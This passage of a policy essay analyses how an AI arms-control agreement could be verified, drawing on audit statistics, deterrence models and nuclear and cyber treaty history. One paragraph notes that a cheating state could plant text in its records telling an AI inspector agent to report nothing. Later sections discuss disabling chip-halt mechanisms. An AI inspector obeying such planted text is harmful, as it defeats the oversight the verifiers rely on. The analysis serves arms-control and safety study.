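The system overview estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day. Auditors would need to read only about 50,000 requests a day to have a good chance of picking a record from the million-conversation campaign, but more than four billion a day if a weapons scientist needed just ten replies. Harack and colleagues reach the same conclusion without calculating it. They argue that a small amount of use might be enough to help create a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use.

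### Ten thousand false alarms

The table assumes that the auditors recognise every violation they read and never accuse an innocent user. Suppose instead that they use a filter that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all other records. If a data centre has 10 million records, of which 100 are violations, the filter will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real.

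If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all will take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. At 17 billion requests a day, the same filter would raise 17 million false alarms a day.

Reading fewer records reduces the work but doesn't make the alarms more reliable. A 1 per cent sample of the 10 million records would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real alarm. The sample would also have a 37 per cent chance of containing no violations. The total number of alarms across all 10 million records wouldn't reveal cheating either. An honest data centre would produce about 10,000, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100, roughly as much as the real violations would add.

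A second filter could help a great deal if its errors were completely independent of the first's. With the same error rates, the two together would leave 98 true alarms and only ten false ones. But both filters would probably wrongly flag many of the same crime novels, virology lectures and security researchers' reports. If every filter wrongly flagged the same tenth of the original false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

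Auditors may do better by looking for campaigns instead of judging records one at a time. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use its models and shows human staff only high-level summaries. According to the system overview, Clio catches coordinated misuse, although Anthropic deliberately does not let its findings trigger automatic enforcement. A million conversations that steer voters towards one candidate would stand out as a group, but auditors could miss ten questions about a virus because they would resemble ordinary traffic from universities.

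False alarms also weaken deterrence. The system overview argues that random checks favour the verifier, because it needs to catch a secretly cheating state only once. Two readers objected that this works only if an alarm reliably indicates cheating. A patient cheat could keep the alarms it triggers within the usual rate of false alarms until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. It could also plant text in its records that instructs the inspector agent to report nothing (prompt injection).

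The draft's proposed tests for tracing false alarms may be enough for checking which model ran, because that question has an unambiguous answer and engineers can investigate a mismatch. The readers' objection is much harder to answer when software has to judge what a text was for, because more testing won't remove the ambiguity.

### When the same text has two purposes

Harack and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer system. The request is useful security work if the system's owner hired that person and misuse if it comes from a criminal, but the exchange with the model may be identical word for word. Chris Painter, then the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, described the same difficulty in 2015. "I don't know what (a) cyberarm is," he said, because a piece of code could serve malicious, research or defensive purposes.

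Inspectors of older weapons could often resolve such doubts with an instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two similar-looking Soviet missiles, only one of which was banned by the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for a model or its output; software "leaves nothing to weigh or count" (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*).

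An agreement could partly avoid the question of motive by regulating who may make certain requests of a model. For example, it might let only licensed security companies working for named clients use the model to search for software flaws. Auditors would then check the user's identity and contract. This would work fairly well against private criminals. But a government suspected of cheating would probably issue the licences itself, and it could license a front company.

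Governments are also likely to demand exemptions for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, the bodies most likely to run a covert campaign. Even a small exemption could defeat the purpose of the promise. If 1 per cent of a state's 100,000 chips were exempt, those 1,000 chips could run the million conversations in less than three hours.

Harack and colleagues suggest two alternatives to a full exemption. A military could prove that it followed particular rules without revealing anything else to the verifier, including where the chips were. Or the parties could agree to check sensitive records only after a delay. A check two years after an election could still embarrass the government responsible, but it would come too late to inform voters in that election.

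Both alternatives still require software that can tell lawful secret work from forbidden secret work. An intelligence agency may legitimately translate extremist propaganda, write messages for its undercover officers and study dangerous pathogens. All of these would probably trigger a filter designed to detect covert misuse.

### What can the effects show?

Investigators can look for evidence of misuse without entering a foreign data centre or knowing which model or chips the attacker used. They can look for fake accounts and suspicious trades, and check orders for synthetic DNA and reports of unusual illnesses.

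DNA screening can stop a private buyer before anyone makes a weapon, whereas disease surveillance detects an attack only after people fall ill. In September 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations, and doctors diagnosed the first recognised case about two weeks later. The FBI did not close the case until 2010, when it blamed Bruce Ivins, an American army scientist who had died before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI had access to the suspected laboratory and its staff, which a foreign government might refuse.

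The table below compares the three forms of misuse. The figure for a financial intrusion comes from a hypothetical case in which 1,000 AI agents each process 10 million tokens on the same model as in the election example.

| Misuse | Computing needed | Physical trace | Time to detection | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying an election | About 10²¹ operations for a million conversations | Almost none; mainly accounts, websites and payments | Hours to months, if anyone is looking | Often good for showing coordination, usually weak for showing who ordered it |
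| Disrupting a market | Almost none for a false story; perhaps 2 × 10²¹ for an intrusion | Almost none; mainly trading records and computer logs | Minutes for a sudden fall in prices, months for quietly altered data | Often good for finding the account or the method, weak for showing a state's intent |
| Developing a biological weapon | Almost none for a few conversations; about 2 × 10²⁴ to train a specialised model | Laboratories, materials, tests and staff | Years for a secret programme, days or weeks for an outbreak | Potentially strong with a witness or access to the site, weak from an outbreak alone |

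None of the three would come near the illustrative limit on training, so the other columns are more useful for comparing them. A biological weapon leaves the most physical evidence but could do the most harm before anyone finds it. An election campaign is easier to notice, but a government can more plausibly deny ordering it.

Effects and data-centre records could be more useful together. Suppose a platform finds 10,000 fake posts. Instead of sampling records at random, the verifier could request a search in the auditing room for those exact texts. A distinctive 200-word post would be very unlikely to match by chance, so this search would avoid most false alarms. Harack and colleagues point out that the search would require a searchable store of everything the monitored models wrote, and that a user can defeat it by editing the text before publishing. Even if the search found nothing, the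 posts could still have come from unmonitored chips.

### The promise of 2015

The closest precedent for a ban on one use of a permitted technology is the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. According to Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015), neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent to provide a competitive advantage" to companies. The promise did not cover hacking for national security, so a state could copy an aircraft manufacturer's files to study a military threat but could not copy the same files to help its own manufacturers compete.

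Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, thought China had apparently accepted this distinction for the first time. The two governments published slightly different wording. The American version said what neither government "will" do, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) said what states "should not" do. Xi used the firmer "will" in his public remarks.

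The agreement provided for no inspections. The two sides promised to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking, and planned to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of their responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Obama could also threaten sanctions on foreign hackers. He had given his government the power to impose them in April, but by October it had not used that power against anyone.

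Private companies did much of the public monitoring. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye had found 262 successful intrusions by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in American organisations' networks. The monthly figure fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

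However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye offered other explanations, including Xi's effort to bring military hackers under central control and punish officials who used state resources for their own ends. It also pointed to public exposure. Security researchers had identified a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with economic espionage in May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a theory that purely commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect.

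Several of these explanations could be true at once. The timing is strong evidence that the promise wasn't the only cause of the drop, but it may still have helped to keep the numbers low. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, the government could restrain at least some of the groups when it wanted to.

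FireEye also had trouble deciding which of the remaining intrusions broke the promise. One group entered an American software company's network in 2012, returned in 2014 to package data about navigation projects, and came back in 2016 to look at files on the same projects. Navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye said it was difficult to classify such cases without seeing how the data was eventually used. An article in Lawfare notes that analysts of state hacking have disagreed much more about the purpose of intrusions than about which country sponsored them. In an election campaign, the content often makes the purpose fairly clear, but the sponsor is harder to identify.

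The companies could also miss thefts. Laura Galante of FireEye said in Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that her company had seen hackers package data in 2015 and 2016 but had not observed them stealing it. But FireEye's own report mentioned a theft from a semiconductor firm in July 2015. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three people linked to a Chinese security company with crimes including the theft of satellite-navigation secrets from the American firm Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them in the indictment, so the case did not establish that Beijing had broken its promise.

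By late 2018 the promise had visibly weakened. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside its terms. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. American officials called this a violation of the 2015 promise, and China denied the accusation. The two countries were by then also in a trade war, so the decline, like the earlier improvement, had more than one possible cause. The agreement had created a forum for discussing requests for help, but no neutral body to examine the evidence and decide who was right.

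## What secrets would inspection expose?

A neutral body with access to both countries' records might have settled some of the disputes over the 2015 hacking promise. But neither government would have wanted foreigners to read its intelligence agencies' files. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of reluctance explains much of the world's failure to limit weapons. A verifier needs enough access to be sure its rival is complying, but the same access may show it where the rival is weak. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

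Their model has one state that could arm secretly and another that could inspect it. In each period a secret project costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the verifier detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught, and S is the benefit that the agreement creates, which the verifier can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating doesn't pay if

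(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the verifier must detect it at least a third of the time. If better technology raises that chance to 20 per cent, the verifier must detect it about 88 per cent of the time.

The trade-off also limits how much access the inspected party will allow. Inspections improve the verifier's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of access the verifier would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected party expects this and refuses to allow that much access. If it can safely accept only inspections that would catch at most 60 per cent of cheating, the two states can agree in the slower case but not in the faster one.

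Without the trade-off, the model always allows an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected party could accept perfect monitoring and cheating would then give it no head start compared with an open arms race. Coe and Vaynman also show that, when there is no agreement, a state in the model refuses inspectors to protect itself in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

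Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated it would learn how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

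Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had run, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers still managed to limit large warships, because spies could watch them being built over several years. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Spies could likewise watch a large AI data centre being built, but a finished model can quickly be switched from civilian to military work, so its uses would be harder to limit.

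Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in races where the trade-off arose, some of which would probably have happened anyway.

### Three inspections or seven?

Fear of spying also affected the talks on banning nuclear tests, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. In July 1962 Khrushchev called the American plan for controls a "legalised system of international espionage", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces a cable from later that month in which the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson added that Khrushchev probably cared even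 more about concealing his "relative weakness". Thompson was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, but his guess matches what the British had feared.

In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on their way to a site, provided that they could confirm they had reached the right place and could search a limited area. He admitted that a suspicious tremor near a secret military site would be "a real problem".

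The argument over the number of inspections was partly a misunderstanding. The United States had previously insisted on 12 to 20 a year. After two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, Soviet officials believed Washington would accept two to four, but Dean maintained he had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, they had talked without an interpreter.

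By April 1963 the gap may have been smaller still. A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said that Washington and London were believed to have suggested 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But the two sides had not agreed on what inspectors could do. Kennedy and the British prime minister called this an impasse in a joint letter, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections first, while the Western governments wanted to start with the procedures.

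On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would accept no inspections. The American envoy Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

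The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests everywhere except underground. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that nobody could tell the two apart without more controls. Negotiators could similarly ban all AI training above a certain size, civilian or military, so that inspectors need not ask what a model is for. This would cost far more than banning peaceful nuclear explosions did, because hardly anyone depended on those, while companies earn money from large models.

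### What could an AI inspector learn?

War on the Rocks points out that evidence of a training run's size could also reveal how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Access to storage or to the chips' memory | Run the model without paying to train it |
| Training methods | Code, logs, or the pattern of traffic between chips | Train an equally good model more cheaply |
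| Customer data | Samples of requests and replies | Blackmail people, or steal business plans |
| Military use | Names of users, or activity that rises during exercises | Choose targets and predict operations |
| Speed of mobilisation | Spare chips, power supplies and repair times | Judge how fast the state could respond in a crisis |

A limit on how much data can leave the site protects some of these secrets much better than others. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains eight trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to copy out at 1,000 bits a second. But a short description of a new training method could leave in under a minute, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether a data centre works for the army.

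### Would a yes-or-no answer be safe?

Negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, faced a similar problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept the idea either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar and stealth technology.

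In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed continuous access to only one production plant. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. The Federation also counts 452 American inspections from July 1988 to check inventories, watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that sites had closed.

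An AI verifier could likewise receive only an agreed answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". War on the Rocks argues that even narrow answers can reveal more over time. A series of them may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published research. It could also store everything and analyse it later with better AI.

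How much a site's reports reveal depends on what the site has to report. If it reports each day whether it is running a large training job, a rival will know after a year when each job started and stopped. If it reports only whether it has done anything forbidden, a compliant site gives the same answer every day and reveals nothing about its lawful work. But an agreement that requires advance warning of large runs needs reports on lawful jobs too, so it would expose more than a simple ban. Less frequent reports would reveal less, but the 29-day breakout in the earlier example could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

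The War on the Rocks article therefore demands "filterability", which means that engineers and institutions can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. Filterability would also cover only information collected through official inspections, so a rival could still learn from other sources, such as job advertisements.

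### A shared site or separate machines?

Harack and colleagues propose installing simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and sending sensitive checks to a special data centre that both governments have examined. The governments would then have to agree on the chips, software and guards at only that site. But the site would be an excellent target for spies, because secrets from many companies would pass through it.

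A neutral country or an international body could run the site. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. In practice, both states must trust that third party to report violations and keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq formally worked for the United Nations.

Alternatively, each government could build its own checking computer, as in the retrofit design described earlier. But because the two machines must agree, either side could block a result by claiming an error. Suppose the pair makes 10,000 checks a day and each machine wrongly reports a problem once in 100,000 checks. They would disagree about once every five days even if neither side cheated, and a government with something to hide could add a few deliberate disagreements that look like these errors.

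A dispute about equipment disrupted the INF inspections too. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan, a huge American machine for X-raying railcars as they left Votkinsk, was ready for use. An intercontinental missile left the plant during the dispute, which Lifflander (2015) describes as a rare low point for the treaty.

### Covers, shrouds and random choices

The New START treaty of 2010 allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover each warhead so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

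The random chip counts described earlier would protect secrets in a similar way. But good procedures didn't protect New START from political conflict. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Under the nuclear arms treaty START, inspectors used agreed size criteria to confirm that a site held no undeclared items, according to rules reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. This helped protect secrets, because inspectors had no reason to open a box too small to hold a missile. Size criteria would not work for model weights, because a trillion of them fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

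The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure called managed access for sites that do lawful but secret work. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to enter only buildings they pick at random. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's final perimeter.

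Random selection would suit a data centre well, but covering equipment and logging off computers would hide what the inspectors had come to check. The 108 hours would also be more dangerous than in a chemical inspection, because an operator can delete a model in minutes, whereas chemicals may leave residues. Cryptographic commitments made before the inspection would at least show that records were missing. No member has ever used the challenge procedure, although inspectors have made thousands of routine visits.

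### Why are chips not like plutonium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system for checking a technology with both civilian and military uses. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail.

| Nuclear tool | AI version | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, which the agency updates twice a day | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments, with labels for country and company | High, because nobody's permission is necessary |
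| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | More details from companies about computing, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because companies must be willing |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware at a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand one |

Krawec rates how easily people could introduce each tool, not how much it would prove. A verifier would learn much more from a hardware list than from a collection of news reports. A public database would also make the filtering problem worse by collecting in one place much of the information a rival needs to interpret narrow answers.

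Nuclear material is a poor comparison for AI. Plutonium emits radiation that instruments can measure, and nobody can copy it as they can copy a model's weights. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. That amount doesn't shrink, while the number of chips needed for a given model falls every year. Counting chips is closer to nuclear accounting than anything inspectors could do about models, because a chip that is taken away will be missing from the count.

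The IAEA's record is also less relevant to the United States and China than it seems. Most of its work is in countries that have promised to have no nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including these two, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, so the IAEA's work sets no precedent for inspecting a great power's military programme. Even under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, reactors and centrifuge plants were monitored much more closely than military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend the lighter monitoring of bases, arguing that access to them could have given Washington targets for a future attack.

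A state can reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy by separating its civilian and military computing before negotiations begin. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then see more of the civilian sites with less risk of exposing secrets, but they would learn little about the military ones.

### Who would control the monitors?

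In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev complained that the controls Washington wanted would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". Soviet negotiators opposed a single administrator for the detection system and demanded a veto over inspections. AI monitoring raises a similar worry, because equipment that can observe chips might also be able to stop them.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would eventually let either the US or Chinese government halt the chips in data centres at any time. It would also require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

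Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. This annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a surveillance state. The rules would cover specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. Plan A's estimate is that training one leading model on ordinary devices would mean linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do secretly. The essay guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. It admits that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 would be a real loss of freedom.

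The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork and inspections, but a weaker one to the complaint about the power to halt chips, since no drug regulator shares its powers with a rival government that could cut off every patient at once. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, a halt order could do as much damage as a blockade. Each government might hold back for fear of retaliation, but the country that depended less on AI would have less to fear. Requiring both governments to approve a halt would prevent this abuse, but it would also let a government that cheated veto a halt against itself.

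A government could also use the monitoring against its own people. Software that searches records for weapons research could search for political dissent if somebody changed the list of forbidden topics, and the foreign verifier might not object. An agreement could require both governments to approve every change to the list and publish it, but that would offer little protection if both wanted to monitor their critics. A company that controlled the chips' keys or software updates would have similar power over its customers, perhaps with less public scrutiny.

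Verification doesn't require a halt switch. The network taps in the retrofit design copy traffic without interrupting it, so two governments could let each other monitor their chips without granting the power to shut them down. A verifier that discovered a forbidden training run would then need another way to make the other side end it.

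## What would deter a state from cheating?

A state that is thinking of breaking an AI agreement has to weigh what it would gain by getting away with it against what it would lose if another state caught it. Game theorists call the simplest version of this choice an inspection game. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss from getting caught, and d the chance of detection. If keeping the agreement counts as zero, cheating is worth

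(1 − d)G − dL

on average. Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means

d > G / (G + L).

If G is 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent when L is 40, and 67 per cent when L is 5. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, up to a point.

Ten independent checks that would each catch cheating one time in ten have a 65 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is more than enough to deter cheating when L is 40 but slightly too low when L is 5, where an eleventh check would be enough. As with the six layers of evidence, the chance is lower if the checks share a flaw.

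Nobody can look up G and L for a real government. Fujimoto and Benz quote two historians of nuclear strategy who call deterrence hard to pin down because "it succeeds when nothing happens". A state that has never cheated may have feared the penalty or never wanted to cheat.

### When does the threat of punishment fail?

If a government thinks a lead in AI would be decisive, G may be enormous. With G at 1,000 and L still at 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 96 per cent. L may also shrink, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals has little reason to fear their sanctions.

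The formula assumes that a state loses its gain when another state catches it. If detection comes too late to take the gain away, d has to exceed G/L instead, which is 25 per cent when L is 40. When L is 5, the state would gain more than it lost even if punishment were certain. A faster breakout also faces fewer checks. If inspectors make one check a month, each with a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, a 29-day breakout will usually face only one.

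Leaders may also expect other states to do nothing about a proven breach. Suppose other states punish one proven breach in four and otherwise let the cheat keep its gain. With L at 40, the chance of detection then has to exceed 80 per cent, instead of 20, to deter cheating. If they punish fewer than one in five, even perfect detection isn't enough.

Punishing innocent states weakens deterrence too, because honesty then gives less protection. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake, the 20 per cent in the first example rises to 28 per cent.

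### What should happen after a suspicious sign?

Suppose a data centre's power meters show a week of heavy use that its declared work doesn't explain. The cause could be a faulty meter, a cooling problem, a commercial job that someone forgot to declare or a forbidden training run. The verifier should start by asking the state to explain. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, gives the state 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the researchers thought too slow for AI.

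If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the state could disclose more. It might hand over maintenance logs, or open that week's records in a sealed auditing room and show that they match hashes it supplied earlier. Such a narrow disclosure exposes few secrets and should be enough to explain most faults.

The next step is a special inspection. In the MIRI draft, inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the decision to send them, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. If nobody stalled, inspectors could arrive about six days after the first question, early enough to interrupt a 29-day run.

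But the decision to inspect requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under that rule, neither country could block an inspection alone on a council of two.

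A state might still refuse an inspection. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Refusal is weak evidence of guilt, so an agreement needs a response that doesn't depend on proving guilt. Under the MIRI draft, if the monitoring body can't get enough assurance about what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This removes the danger while the dispute continues, although a hostile state could invent suspicions to idle its rival's chips.

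Finally, somebody has to rule on whether a state cheated. They should be able to rule that a case remains unresolved, which could justify closer monitoring but not punishment. Without that option, officials will feel pressure to find a violation when they only have a suspicion.

American officials misread evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Part of the evidence was a purchase of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. Iraq had also destroyed many of its old weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and couldn't document it, so outsiders took the missing records as a sign of hidden weapons.

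In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council, as fact, that Iraq was hiding stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The US-led invasion began 13 days later. Investigators never found the alleged stockpiles, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

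A chip register would have gaps like those in Iraq's records. A missing chip might be in a secret data centre, or it might have broken and been scrapped without a record. A procedure for publishing the specialists' dissent and letting the inspectors finish would have made the case against Iraq look much weaker, but it might not have stopped a government that wanted war for other reasons.

### Racing again, or cutting off trade

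If a state proves that its rival has cheated, it can resume its own AI development. It needs nobody's permission, and the threat is believable because the victim would want to catch up anyway. But doing so would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, with the cheater ahead. The threat is also weak against a state that expects to win the race.

An agreement could reduce a cheating state's head start by letting each state keep some chips in reserve. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes "cold storage" chips that both sides could use if the deal collapsed. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the reserves would match each country's share of computing before the deal: 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. The reserves would therefore reassure the United States more than China.

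Sanctions and chip cut-offs are less dangerous than a new race, but they work slowly and the target can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Beijing, which controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, responded to American trade pressure by restricting their export. Supply chains also shifted to get around American tariffs. A cheating state would keep the chips it already has after a cut-off, and Washington already blocks sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten.

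Cutting off a state's supply of AI chips becomes more effective with time. Scher and colleagues note that the chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so a state that can't replace them will fall behind. Their draft agreement would normally prevent countries outside it from buying AI chips, which would make expulsion a serious penalty. This would put heavy pressure on a country that imports its chips, but less on China, which is building its own supply chain.

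### A power to halt the other side's chips

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how Plan A's power to halt chips would work. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China's. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

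The data centres' locations are part of the deterrent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that a state couldn't defend a data centre next to its rival, but could destroy it before the rival seized it. If the data centres were further away, the two sides might fight over them, or decide that destroying them wasn't worth the trouble.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that the threat would work in time. Under Plan A, companies hold back their software but increase their computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033,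 and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. A government that needed several days to confirm a violation and decide what to do could respond too late.

Forethought is even more worried that leaders would not carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage the punishment. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both would have to rely on their cold storage. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but after the destruction it would have a tenth as much. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

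A government could first withhold messages, which is milder and reversible, but a state that had prepared carefully to cheat might have disabled the shutdown mechanism. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually order the destruction of data centres without human approval. This would prevent hesitation but remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake. If such a system made one judgement an hour and wrongly detected a violation once in a million judgements, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of destroying an innocent country's data centres within ten years.

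Another option is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less computing power to misuse if the deal failed. The co-author's essay argues for adding chips instead, because guards can watch chips while algorithms leak to secret projects. It cites a colleague's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and gives a risk of about 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake the deal or force its members to abandon it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that Plan A explains how each side could destroy the other's computing power but has no decision procedures.

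### The MIRI draft treaty

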